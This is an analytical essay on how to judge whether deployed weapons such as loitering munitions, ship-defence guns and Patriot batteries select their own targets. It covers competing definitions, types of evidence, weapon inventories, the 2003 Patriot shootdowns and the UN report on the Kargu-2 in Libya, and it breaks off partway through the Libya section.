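# Measuring how autonomous deployed weapons really are

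## What is being measured when a weapon is called autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, includes in this category the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, similar systems that protect armoured vehicles, and some drones. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always while a person watches and can step in.

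Public debate now centres on smaller, cheaper weapons, especially the attack drones used in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Both armies jam the radio signals that link a drone to its pilot or to satellite navigation, so both value drones that can finish a mission without those signals. Governments, manufacturers and journalists often call these drones autonomous, but outsiders can rarely check this because they seldom see which decisions the machine made and which a person made.

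A video released in late January 2024 showed an attack by a Russian Lancet-3, a loitering munition (an expendable flying weapon that can wait over an area before it attacks). According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, the drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. Three different accounts fit the video. A pilot may have steered by hand until impact, using the lock only as an on-screen aid, and missed. A pilot may instead have picked out the vehicle and left the final approach to software, which lost the vehicle among the clutter. Or software may have found the vehicle and selected it for attack, with no person involved in the choice, and then mistaken the debris for it.

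The institute, a Washington research group, mentions the video alongside reports of glitches in the drone's lock-on mode, which makes hand steering the least likely of these possibilities. Who chose the vehicle is still unclear. The following month, Western experts questioned how automated the Lancet-3 was and whether it could reliably recognise objects.

### The functions inside one attack

Telling such accounts apart requires looking at each function in the attack separately. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2017) takes this functional approach because it considers talk of autonomy as a general attribute of a whole system "imprecise, if not meaningless". For an attack drone, six functions matter.

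Navigation brings the weapon to the area and keeps it on course. A pilot can do this over a video link, an autopilot can follow stored coordinates using satellite positioning, or software can compare the camera picture with a map. Target recognition consists of detection, which is noticing that something is there in the sensor data, and classification, which is sorting it into a class such as truck or tank. A person does both by looking at a screen, while software searches for stored patterns. Software also makes different mistakes from people. SIPRI cites research in which a change too small for the eye to notice could make a program label an image of a lion as a library.

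Target selection is the decision to attack a particular object. People often confuse it with target recognition. If software draws boxes around three trucks on a pilot's screen and the pilot picks which one to attack, the software only recognizes targets. Adding a rule that sends the drone at the box with the highest score turns the same camera, chip and recognition software into a self-targeting weapon, one that selects the target itself within an area or class of objects that people have set. The change may require only a little code or one menu setting.

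Tracking means following the chosen object while both it and the drone move, and the strike is the final dive and detonation. When software steers the weapon onto a target in the last part of the flight, engineers call this terminal guidance. If a person has already chosen the target, it is usually called last-mile guidance.

The three accounts of the Lancet video then divide the work as follows.

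| Function | Piloted to impact | Last-mile guidance | Self-targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Pilot | Pilot or software | Pilot or software |
| Detection | Pilot | Pilot or software | Software |
| Classification | Pilot | Pilot or software | Software |
| Target selection | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Tracking | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Strike | Pilot | Software | Software |

Software can take over all the other functions in the table without making the drone self-targeting. Ukrainian companies automate drones in roughly this way, one function at a time. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes companies developing target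 recognition, tracking and navigation as separate products, while people still decided whether to attack. Each product was often a compact chip with its software, sometimes with a camera, and could be fitted to many different airframes.

An older set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. A human on the loop can only supervise the weapon and stop it, and a human out of the loop has no part in it after launch. These labels are useful, but which one applies depends on the radio link as much as on the weapon. If jamming cuts the link to a supervised weapon in mid-flight, its supervisor is out of the loop. The labels can also obscure a person's role. The Kyiv Independent describes Ukrainian drones that keep heading for the object their pilot clicked on after interference has broken the connection. Nobody can call off such a drone in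 its last seconds, although a person chose its target.

### Two definitions and a column of tanks

The most widely quoted official definition is American. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can override. The 2012 version had "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new text drops the adjective. Little follows from the change, since the glossary defines an operator as a person. (The White House ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening the definition to cover command software.)

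Much of the directive's practical effect comes from its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is one that its makers and users intend to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Such a weapon may find, track, identify and prioritise possible targets, choose when to fire and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A specific target group must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class, such as a model of tank.

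The ICRC defines autonomous weapons in almost the same way, as weapons that select and apply force to one or more targets without human intervention, but it also describes how they work. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when information from its sensors matches a "target profile", a generalised description such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, points out that the vehicle or the victim therefore triggers the strike, and the user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or where and when. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, he also explains that a landmine already works like this, so it counts as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, and that autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence.

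The two definitions agree on last-mile guidance. The ICRC excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or locking onto a target that somebody has already defined, and the Pentagon would class them as semi-autonomous. The definitions differ on groups of targets. For example, a sensor-fused munition searches the ground beneath it and fires when its sensor finds something that looks like a vehicle. A gunner might see a column of enemy tanks and fire the munition at that column.

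The ICRC lists sensor-fused munitions by name as autonomous weapons. A gunner who fires one at a formation of tanks does not know which vehicle it will hit, or whether a bus will be on the road by then. Under the wording of US Directive 3000.09, the same shot most naturally counts as semi-autonomous, because the formation is a specific target group and an operator selected it. If the gunner fires the identical munition into a valley to hit whatever tanks may be there, the US label also becomes autonomous, because "tanks" is only a class of target.

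This makes the American category hard for an outsider to apply. The category depends on what the operator selected and how the crew meant to use the weapon. Under the directive, even some missiles that lock on only after launch count as semi-autonomous, if tactics and procedures make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view. An outsider cannot learn those procedures by examining a wreck.

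Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the directive does not clearly resolve. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search for the tanks one by one, it is doubtful whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected. The ICRC's definition gives a quicker answer because it depends only on whether a sensor match triggers the force.

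Any count of autonomous weapons depends heavily on the definition used. A census using the ICRC's definition would have to include mines, while Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines at all. Some definitions are much narrower than either. SIPRI quotes a 2017 British military definition that reserved the word for machines capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which would seem to exclude nearly everything in the ICRC's list. CSIS, in its study of Ukraine, defined autonomy as the ability to reach goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings, and concluded that it was not yet present on the battlefield there. The ICRC calls the use of autonomous weapons in armed conflict a reality, and both claims can be true because they rest on different definitions.

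Everyday usage is even looser. CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, and that its military often used "autonomous" for anything unmanned or for a drone with some basic automatic function. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and drones that people steered remotely throughout.

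### Why a single score misleads

One way to avoid these disputes is to rate each weapon's autonomy on a scale, as manufacturers like to do. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian drone company the Fourth Law, presented its last-mile targeting as the first of five steps towards drones that run their own missions, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*. This is a reasonable plan for developing a product, but it has a defect as a measurement, which is easy to see with the six functions.

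If either a person or software can perform each of the six functions, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide the work. Adding a third option for each, in which software acts while a person supervises, gives 3⁶ = 729. Many of these combinations, though not all, make engineering sense, and a five-step scale ranks them in a single order.

A score that counts the functions performed by software or a mechanism can rank a weapon whose target a person chose as more autonomous than one whose target nobody chose. A long-range drone that flies its own route, spots and classifies vehicles, waits for a person to choose one, and then tracks and hits it would score five out of six. A landmine would score four. It does not navigate or track, but it detects weight, compares it with a threshold, and on that basis "selects" a target and detonates. Giving target selection more weight would fix this ranking, but the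 score would then mostly reflect that one function, which would be clearer to report directly.

Scales based on sophistication have similar problems. Engineers sometimes classify machines as automatic, automated or autonomous according to how well they cope with uncertainty. SIPRI found that experts disagree about the boundaries between these categories and that the distinction is hard to measure in practice. A crude machine may also choose its own targets when a more sophisticated one leaves that choice to a person.

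The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended in briefing slides on autonomy that the department abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy and develop a reference framework instead. According to SIPRI's summary, the board's 2012 report found such levels a waste of time and money. The board's further reason, which is more debatable, was that people supervise all systems to some degree, so no weapon is fully autonomous. That may be true over a weapon's whole life, from design to launch, but it does little to establish whether a person or the weapon chose a particular target.

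### Capability, software, mode and frequency

Two people who agree on the function and the definition can still be arguing about different things, because the claim that a drone selects its own targets may refer to any of four quantities.

The hardware determines what the weapon could do with suitable software, depending on whether it has a camera, a processor fast enough to analyse the pictures on board, and a connection from that processor to the flight controls. The installed software determines what the weapon can currently do, and this may change with an update. The operating mode is the setting a crew uses on a given mission, and one weapon may have both piloted and self-targeting modes. Frequency is the share of attacks in which crews use the self-targeting mode.

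The second and third of these often differ in modern weapons. Just Security describes weapons that can run an attack from start to finish but that armed forces field as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Its main example is the Altius drone from the American company Anduril. According to the article, the drone can execute a whole mission cycle, and the company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. A survey could therefore classify the same drone in three ways, depending on whether the compiler relied on its abilities, its marketing or the interview. For internal review, Directive 3000.09 uses the most autonomous mode that the designers intend, so a weapon is exempt as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode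 in which it is meant to function as an autonomous weapon.

The quantities are linked, and the links run one way. Of all the drone attacks in some period, let *h* be the share flown with hardware that could support self-targeting, *s* the share flown with self-targeting software installed as well, and *m* the share in which the crew actually used it. Then

*m* ≤ *s* ≤ *h*.

A high *h* is compatible with an *m* of zero. A single proven case of self-targeting shows that suitable software and hardware exist, but establishes only that *m* is not zero. Evidence that a drone lacked a capability also shows that the drone did not use it. For example, if a complete wreck has no processor capable of analysing images, that drone did not select a target from its camera picture.

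A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" made the same distinction in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, saying that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. The two halves of that remark could support opposite headlines. Purchase figures can be misread in a similar way. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds that the country built that year. That percentage cannot serve as an estimate of *m*, because it describes equipment and because "AI-enhanced" also covers navigation and last-mile guidance.

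### Which evidence bears on what

Most kinds of public evidence bear more strongly on some of the four quantities than on others.

| Evidence | What the hardware could do | What the installed software does | Mode used in an attack | How often crews use that mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brochure | Seller's claim | Seller's claim, perhaps about another version | None | None |
| Official statement | Speaker's word | Speaker's word | Speaker's word | Speaker's word |
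| Footage | Some clues | Some clues, such as a visible lock | Weak | Very weak, since someone chose which clips to release |
| Wreckage | Strong | Partial, if memory chips survive | Weak | Weak; many wrecks show how common the parts are |
| Software | Indirect | Strong | Shows the available modes, sometimes the settings | None |
| Mission log | Indirect | Good | Strong, if authentic | Strong, if the logs are a fair sample |

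Brochures deserve to rank low as evidence because defence contractors, as Just Security observes, will often describe a product in whatever terms win the contract. Even an accurate brochure would describe only what a customer can buy, and the customer decides how to use it.

An official statement can address any of the four quantities, even frequency, but its value depends on what the speaker knows and is willing to disclose. In June 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official told reporters that Directive 3000.09 always keeps a human operator "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how officials may approve weapons that need no operator input after activation. The official may have described actual practice correctly but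 was wrong about the rule, and a reader who relied on the statement would wrongly conclude that American policy prohibits such weapons.

Video of a drone's impact, however sharp, does not show whether the drone was used autonomously. This problem came up after a United Nations panel reported on the use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, in Libya. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for the ICRC, reprints an article from The Verge in which the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn called autonomy a matter of programming and said that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". In the same article, Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the drone could be used autonomously but added that nobody necessarily knew whether it had been. McDonald was distinguishing the drone's capability from the mode in which it was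 used. Footage of the pilot's screen and hands might show the mode, but a crew has to record it and someone has to release it.

Wreckage is more reliable evidence. A teardown, the examination of a captured weapon's parts and software, can identify the processor and camera with little dispute. Reading the program is harder. CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms encrypt the onboard software because an adversary can copy hardware within weeks, and this encryption would also hinder an independent investigator. Even fully readable code would show only which modes a drone had and perhaps how its crew set it up for its last flight, not what the crews of other drones did.

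The remaining source is the mission log, a record of commands, modes and times kept by the drone or its control station. It is the best evidence of who selected the target, but armed forces have obvious reasons to keep it secret. The Pentagon has been reluctant to release even much less detailed information. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that, after the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09, officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through the review for autonomous systems or would do so.

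## Early automatic weapons and the first attempts to count them, 1980 to 2017

According to SIPRI, Bell Laboratories and a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. Target recognition software followed in the 1970s. Every weapon in service by 2017 that selected its own targets used a program to compare sensor measurements, such as an object's speed, a radio signal or the outline of a hull, with limits or patterns that people had stored in advance. Machine learning for target recognition was still experimental.

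### How these weapons pick a target

Guns that defend ships follow the simplest rules. The American Phalanx is a radar-directed rapid-fire gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Its radar tracks an object, and its computer checks that the object is coming closer, that its predicted path ends at the ship, and that its speed lies between two limits, which the crew can adjust. If several objects pass these tests, guns of this type generally fire first at the most immediate threat.

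None of the three tests identifies the object. A friendly jet flying fast and straight at the ship could pass them all, and few guns of this type carry equipment for requesting identification from an aircraft. Crews therefore usually load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and mark zones where it is safe to shoot.

Air defence systems usually have two operating modes, one with a human in the loop and one with a human on the loop. SIPRI assumed that guns such as the Phalanx normally run with a human on the loop because they have so little time to react, but it found too little public information to compare how navies actually use them. The operating mode is easier to infer for systems that protect tanks. To stop a missile fired from ten metres away, such a system has to react in about half a millisecond, which is too fast for a human to approve the shot.

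Classifying targets is harder for Patriot, an American ground-based system, because it can fire at both aircraft and missiles over a much larger area. Its computers classify each object on radar by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers a coded "friend or foe" signal. The crew see the result as an icon on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains.

The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from around 1990, was built to attack, and it looks for radio emissions. Its crew program a route and a search area before launch. On arrival, the Harpy switches on a receiver and circles for up to two hours. An air defence radar has to transmit in order to work, and its signal differs from those of other equipment, so a program can compare what the receiver picks up with stored examples. When it finds a match, the Harpy dives at the source. The crew have chosen an area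 and a class of target, but not a particular radar. The original Harpy has no other mode, so for this weapon, unusually, proof of an attack is also proof of self-targeting. (Later models, including the Harop, added a mode in which an operator supervises and can call off the attack.)

Some missiles search for a shape instead. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone can fly to an assigned area and scan it by radar for armoured vehicles, reportedly rejecting cars, buses and buildings. Operators of Norway's Naval Strike Missile turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional heat models, and the missile uses its infrared camera to find a ship that matches. Before launching either missile, a person has to judge whether friendly forces or civilians might be in the search area. The Brimstone can also follow a laser beam that somebody points at one vehicle, so whether it selects its own target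 depends on the mode used.

Scene matching, which the land-attack version of the American Tomahawk cruise missile uses, counts as navigation because it finds a place, even though it involves a camera, a stored image and a pattern-matching program. Planners store pictures of the ground at chosen points on the route. As the missile passes over one of these points, its camera takes a picture, and its computer shifts the new picture across the stored one to find the best match. The size of the shift shows how far the missile has drifted. The missile then corrects its course and flies on to coordinates that people chose before launch. If the target was a missile launcher that has since driven away, the Tomahawk hits the empty spot. An anti-ship Tomahawk of the 1980s did search an area for its target, so the name Tomahawk alone doesn't show whether a missile does this.

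### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. On 22 March a missile destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, according to The Register (2004), two missiles hit an American F/A-18C on its way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

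The British board of inquiry into the Tornado accident had much more evidence than the wreckage, which could not have shown whether a crew or a computer decided to fire. That evidence included the aircraft's data recorder, statements from British and American witnesses, and information from a parallel US Army investigation. The board's findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

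The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Their screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an identification request and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. Because people made the decision to fire, there was a human in the loop in the ordinary sense.

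The board's other findings suggest that this human role was limited. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile drew on missile models from all over the world and were "very broad", although the threat from Iraq was much narrower. Training had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Their system lacked the codes for one kind of identification request, and the Tornado did not answer the other kind, probably because its transponder had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

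The summary also lists "autonomous" operation of the battery among the causes. Here the word means that the battery was working with poor links to its headquarters, but a researcher searching documents for "autonomous" could easily mistake it for evidence that a weapon fired by itself.

US Central Command agreed with the British board about who fired. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators concluded the crew had followed existing procedures, and that officials blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's failed transponder. The British board named eight contributory factors, including the transponder and the software's criteria. The British account seems more useful because it explains why a single electrical fault was enough to kill two people.

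The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success over the whole campaign, but found its operating protocol "largely automatic" and poorly suited to the conditions. The system was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in thirty days it engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same skies. The board estimated that the some 60 Patriot units deployed could have sighted friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

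If a system has *N* chances to mistake a harmless object for a target, and errs with probability *q* each time, the expected number of mistakes is *N* × *q*. For example, two million sightings at a hypothetical error rate of one in a million would give two expected mistakes. Patriot's record looks much worse when mistakes are measured against shots fired rather than sightings. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of engagements, which is consistent with two aircraft out of eleven targets.

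The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) suggests one reason this would be hard. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

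The public evidence on the Navy jet is weaker. The board's unclassified summary indicates that the system misidentified it as a ballistic missile, but does not establish whether the crew or the computer launched. The full report is secret, and the board warned that the data were often insufficient to determine exact causes.

In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly registered an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress, believed that a fighter was descending to attack them. People decided to fire at both the airliner and the Tornado, so "in the loop" describes both cases, even though the first error was the crew's with the airliner and the computer's with the Tornado. Investigators need records and witnesses to tell such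 cases apart. They had both in 2003, partly because the dead were allies and the Patriot crews were available to answer questions. Attacks on an enemy are rarely investigated this way.

### Two inventories

Inquiries explain single events, but nobody had a good list of the weapons themselves until the mid-2010s, when governments were already discussing restrictions. In three years of expert meetings at the United Nations, delegates typically mentioned only two or three existing examples, such as the Harpy, according to *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (Kumar, 2016). The ICRC asked for more data. An early scoring exercise by the German research institute SWP (2015) covered eleven weapons and used assumed values.

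Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, then compiled a dataset of 284 deployed systems. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2017) gives the number as 256 "to date". Roff picked the largest manufacturers in each of the five largest arms-exporting countries (the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France) and used publicly available information to code the systems they made. Because Israel is not among the five, this selection rule excludes the maker of the Harpy, the clearest existing example of a self-targeting weapon built for attack.

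Roff coded each system on about twenty variables. Most took the value 1 if the system had a capability, such as homing or ranking targets, and 0 if it did not. Fifteen key variables fed into three indices. Self-mobility covered movement and navigation, self-direction covered finding and sorting targets, and self-determination covered planning, learning and similar abilities. Each index was a weighted sum, scaled so that the highest possible score was 1. For yes-or-no variables *x* with weights *w*, that amounts to

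index = Σ*wx* / Σ*w*.

Most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, and few if any had self-determination. The self-determination index has five components: the decision to engage, automatic data sharing, setting goals, changing goals, and learning. With equal weights, a weapon that decides to attack by itself but does nothing else on the list would score 0.2, the same as a weapon that shares data automatically but leaves every attack to a person. The index therefore can't show how many weapons decide for themselves what to attack. The underlying variables are more informative because one of them records the engagement decision directly.

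Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen compiled a broader inventory for SIPRI. As of April 2017, it listed 381 systems deployed or under development in twelve countries, including Israel. Of these, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed, and 11 had unknown status. They recorded which functions each system could perform autonomously in five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, cooperation with other systems, and monitoring its own condition. Mobility was the most common, with 277 systems. Autonomy supported at least one step of targeting in 154 systems, which divide as follows.

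| Role of the targeting software | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can attack without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
| Advises an operator, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Advises an operator, but may also be able to attack by itself | 31 |
| Finds targets for others, from a system that is unarmed (in one case, possibly armed) | 24 |

Most of the 49 systems defend ships, bases and vehicles against incoming projectiles. SIPRI found only four operational models of loitering munition that could find and attack targets by themselves, all of them Israeli.

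The dataset has 49 weapons that could attack alone, or 13 percent of the total, and another 31 for which this is unclear. If all 31 could, the count would rise to 80, or 21 percent. Most of the unclear cases are air defence systems. Although this kind of weapon is familiar and widely owned, open sources were not enough to establish what these systems could do.

SIPRI also left guided munitions out of the count because mapping them would have needed its own study, so the Brimstone and the Naval Strike Missile appear only in a separate sample. Turkey was not one of the twelve countries, although SIPRI noted that Turkey was developing loitering munitions. The figures count models rather than individual weapons, so a gun installed on hundreds of ships adds one to the total, as does a single prototype.

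A more basic problem is that both inventories depend on what manufacturers, armed forces and journalists chose to publish. For example, SIPRI cites Kongsberg, which makes the Naval Strike Missile, for the claim that the missile has almost no chance of hitting a civilian ship by mistake. SIPRI noted that newspaper articles and sales brochures probably left out most of what systems could do to monitor their own condition. It also marked entries where information was thin or contradictory, but an error shared by all the published descriptions would enter the dataset unmarked.

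Neither inventory can show how often anyone used these capabilities. For example, the South Korean manufacturer DODAAM designed the Super aEgis II, a gun turret that detects people by their heat and movement, to carry out a whole attack alone. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and then give the command to shoot. DODAAM said all its current customers used that mode. SIPRI rightly lists the turret among sentry weapons with autonomous engagement because it has that capability, but if DODAAM was telling the truth, no customer was using it. The same list includes two other sentry guns that, according to SIPRI's own text, could reportedly only alert an operator.

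Both projects therefore gathered evidence about hardware and software (*h* and *s*) but almost none about use (*m*). They also counted types of weapon, whereas *h*, *s* and *m* are shares of attacks, and no reweighting of the tables can convert those counts into shares of attacks.

Both datasets are also snapshots. SIPRI's figures stop in April 2017, and Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) announced that Roff's database was available on Arizona State University's website. It is unclear whether anyone has maintained either dataset since. Later surveys were separate projects. *Where to draw the line* (Slijper, 2017) examined the trend for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, which hired outside arms specialists to review the technical basis.

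### Are autonomous weapons old?

The inventories supported the view that the public debate had started several decades late. SIPRI concluded that weapons able to select and attack targets without human involvement "do not belong to a distant future", and found automatic air defence systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries. One argument is that autonomy itself cannot be objectionable if such weapons have long been in service without much protest, and that a ban on everything that selects and attacks targets would cover equipment that navies depend on.

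Some of the usual examples of early autonomy are weaker precedents for self-targeting than they appear. An article in Just Security traces elements of autonomy to the homing torpedoes of the Second World War. But *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, in Popular Science, quotes Roff's definition of homing as the ability to follow "an identified target". If a person identified the target, a homing weapon is a precedent for last-mile guidance and proves little about self-targeting. The Phalanx, the Harpy and mines are much better precedents.

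The usual reply is that these precedents are real but don't settle much. A Phalanx reacts to a narrow signature, in a small zone around the ship, for a short time, and under supervision. Almost nothing except a weapon flies at a warship at missile speed, so in the terms used for Patriot, both *N* and *q* are small. A drone searching a road for trucks would come across many harmless vehicles, many of which would look like its targets. SIPRI found that the target recognition software of the time could mostly identify only large, distinctive military objects, and false detections rose sharply in bad weather or against a cluttered background.

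Armed forces also appeared to treat automatic air defences differently from weapons that search for their own targets. The United States, Britain and Germany all relied on automatic air defences. They also began developing loitering munitions that would search an area and attack by themselves, but none of those projects got beyond development. Cost and technical problems were partly responsible, and according to SIPRI, so was the controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times.

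The reply holds up best for the ship guns and worst for the Harpy, which has a narrow target signature but can hunt over a wide area of enemy territory for hours without supervision. Patriot is awkward for both sides because it was an established defensive system with a crew in charge, yet it killed three allied airmen when many friendly aircraft were in the air and its software's criteria were too loose. So neither long service nor a defensive purpose makes a weapon safe in new surroundings. Safety depends more on how many harmless objects the weapon will meet, how closely they resemble its targets, and whether a person has the time and information to notice a mistake. SIPRI suggested that diplomats take weapons already in use and ask at what point a larger area, a longer search or a weaker human role would make them unacceptable.

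Those conditions were already changing. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reports that companies were proposing autonomous weapons for different environments than before, and that producers from China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe had joined the earlier leaders from the United States, Western Europe, South Korea and Israel.

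## Loitering munitions in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 to 2021

The Kargu-2, one of the new Turkish weapons, soon became the most famous example in the debate. It is a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives at its target. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), it weighs 7 kilograms, has a range of 10 kilometres and can fly for half an hour. The Turkish military has used it since 2018. Its maker, the state-owned STM, advertised software that could recognise vehicles and people in camera images, which would give it a much wider choice of targets than the radar-hunting Harpy. In spring 2021, news outlets around the world reported that Kargu-2s might have hunted down soldiers in Libya without a person in control.

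### Two sentences in a UN report

By 2020 Libya's civil war had become a fight between the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord in Tripoli and the forces of Khalifa Haftar, which had attacked the city in April 2019. On 27 March 2020 the government's prime minister announced a counter-offensive. Government troops broke out of Tripoli, supported by howitzers, rocket launchers and Turkish drones, and by early June they had pushed Haftar's forces away from the city.

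The claim about the Kargu-2 comes from the 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), by a UN panel that mainly investigated breaches of sanctions, including an arms embargo. On page 17, the Panel wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops, as had other types of loitering munition. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operators, which gave them "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

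Neither sentence establishes who chose the targets. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a larger, piloted drone carried out any given attack. A drone can attack without a data link in at least three ways: it can fly to stored coordinates and explode there, follow a vehicle that its pilot picked out before the link went down, or search an area and pick a vehicle itself. Only the third is self-targeting. "Find" suggests a search, but "capability" refers to what the weapon could do, and the Panel did not write that any crew had used it that way.

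The Panel did not give a date, place or target for any Kargu-2 attack. News reports, including one by Middle East Eye, dated the attack to March 2020, but 27 March is only the day the prime minister announced the offensive. In its table of embargo violations, the Panel gives 27 May as the date it identified the Kargu-2.

The Panel also did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The next paragraph of its report uses the phrase "significant casualties" to describe losses of Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, which the drones and loitering munitions were destroying. The Verge article that Rešlová reprints applied the phrase to Haftar's forces as a whole, but it correctly pointed out that the Panel had not said outright that autonomous robots killed people.

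The Panel's evidence is only partly public. A footnote in that part of the report lists the sources together: confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The sentence about programming has no reference of its own. Where the report mentions the Kargu-2, it cites annex 30, a one-page infographic in a series that documents weapons transfers. Turkey's transfer of the Kargu-2 broke the embargo whichever mode the crews later used, so the Panel had little reason to establish the mode.

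The Panel could be very thorough when a finding depended on such details. To show that the cargo ship Bana had carried Turkish arms to Tripoli, it combined gaps in the ship's tracking signal, a fuel receipt from the port, written testimony from three crew members, and the crew's photographs of howitzers and anti-aircraft guns on board. It published nothing comparable on how anyone operated a Kargu-2. The pandemic had restricted its travel to Libya, and Turkey did not give detailed answers to its questions about arms supplies.

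The same table lists a Harpy, which is a better candidate for self-targeting than the Kargu-2 that the press focused on. The Panel identified the Harpy on 6 April 2020 but named no country as responsible for the transfer. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists Turkey among the Harpy's users. An attack by an original Harpy would have been self-targeting by design, but the entry records only a transfer. Haftar's crews also sometimes ran their Pantsirs on cameras alone, which would have given a Harpy no radar signal to home in on.

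### From the report to the headlines

The report came out in March 2021 and attracted little attention for two months. According to *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Zachary Kallenborn and the journalist David Hambling were the first to report the passage. In the headline of his 20 May article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Kallenborn asked whether a flying killer robot had been used in Libya and answered "Quite possibly".

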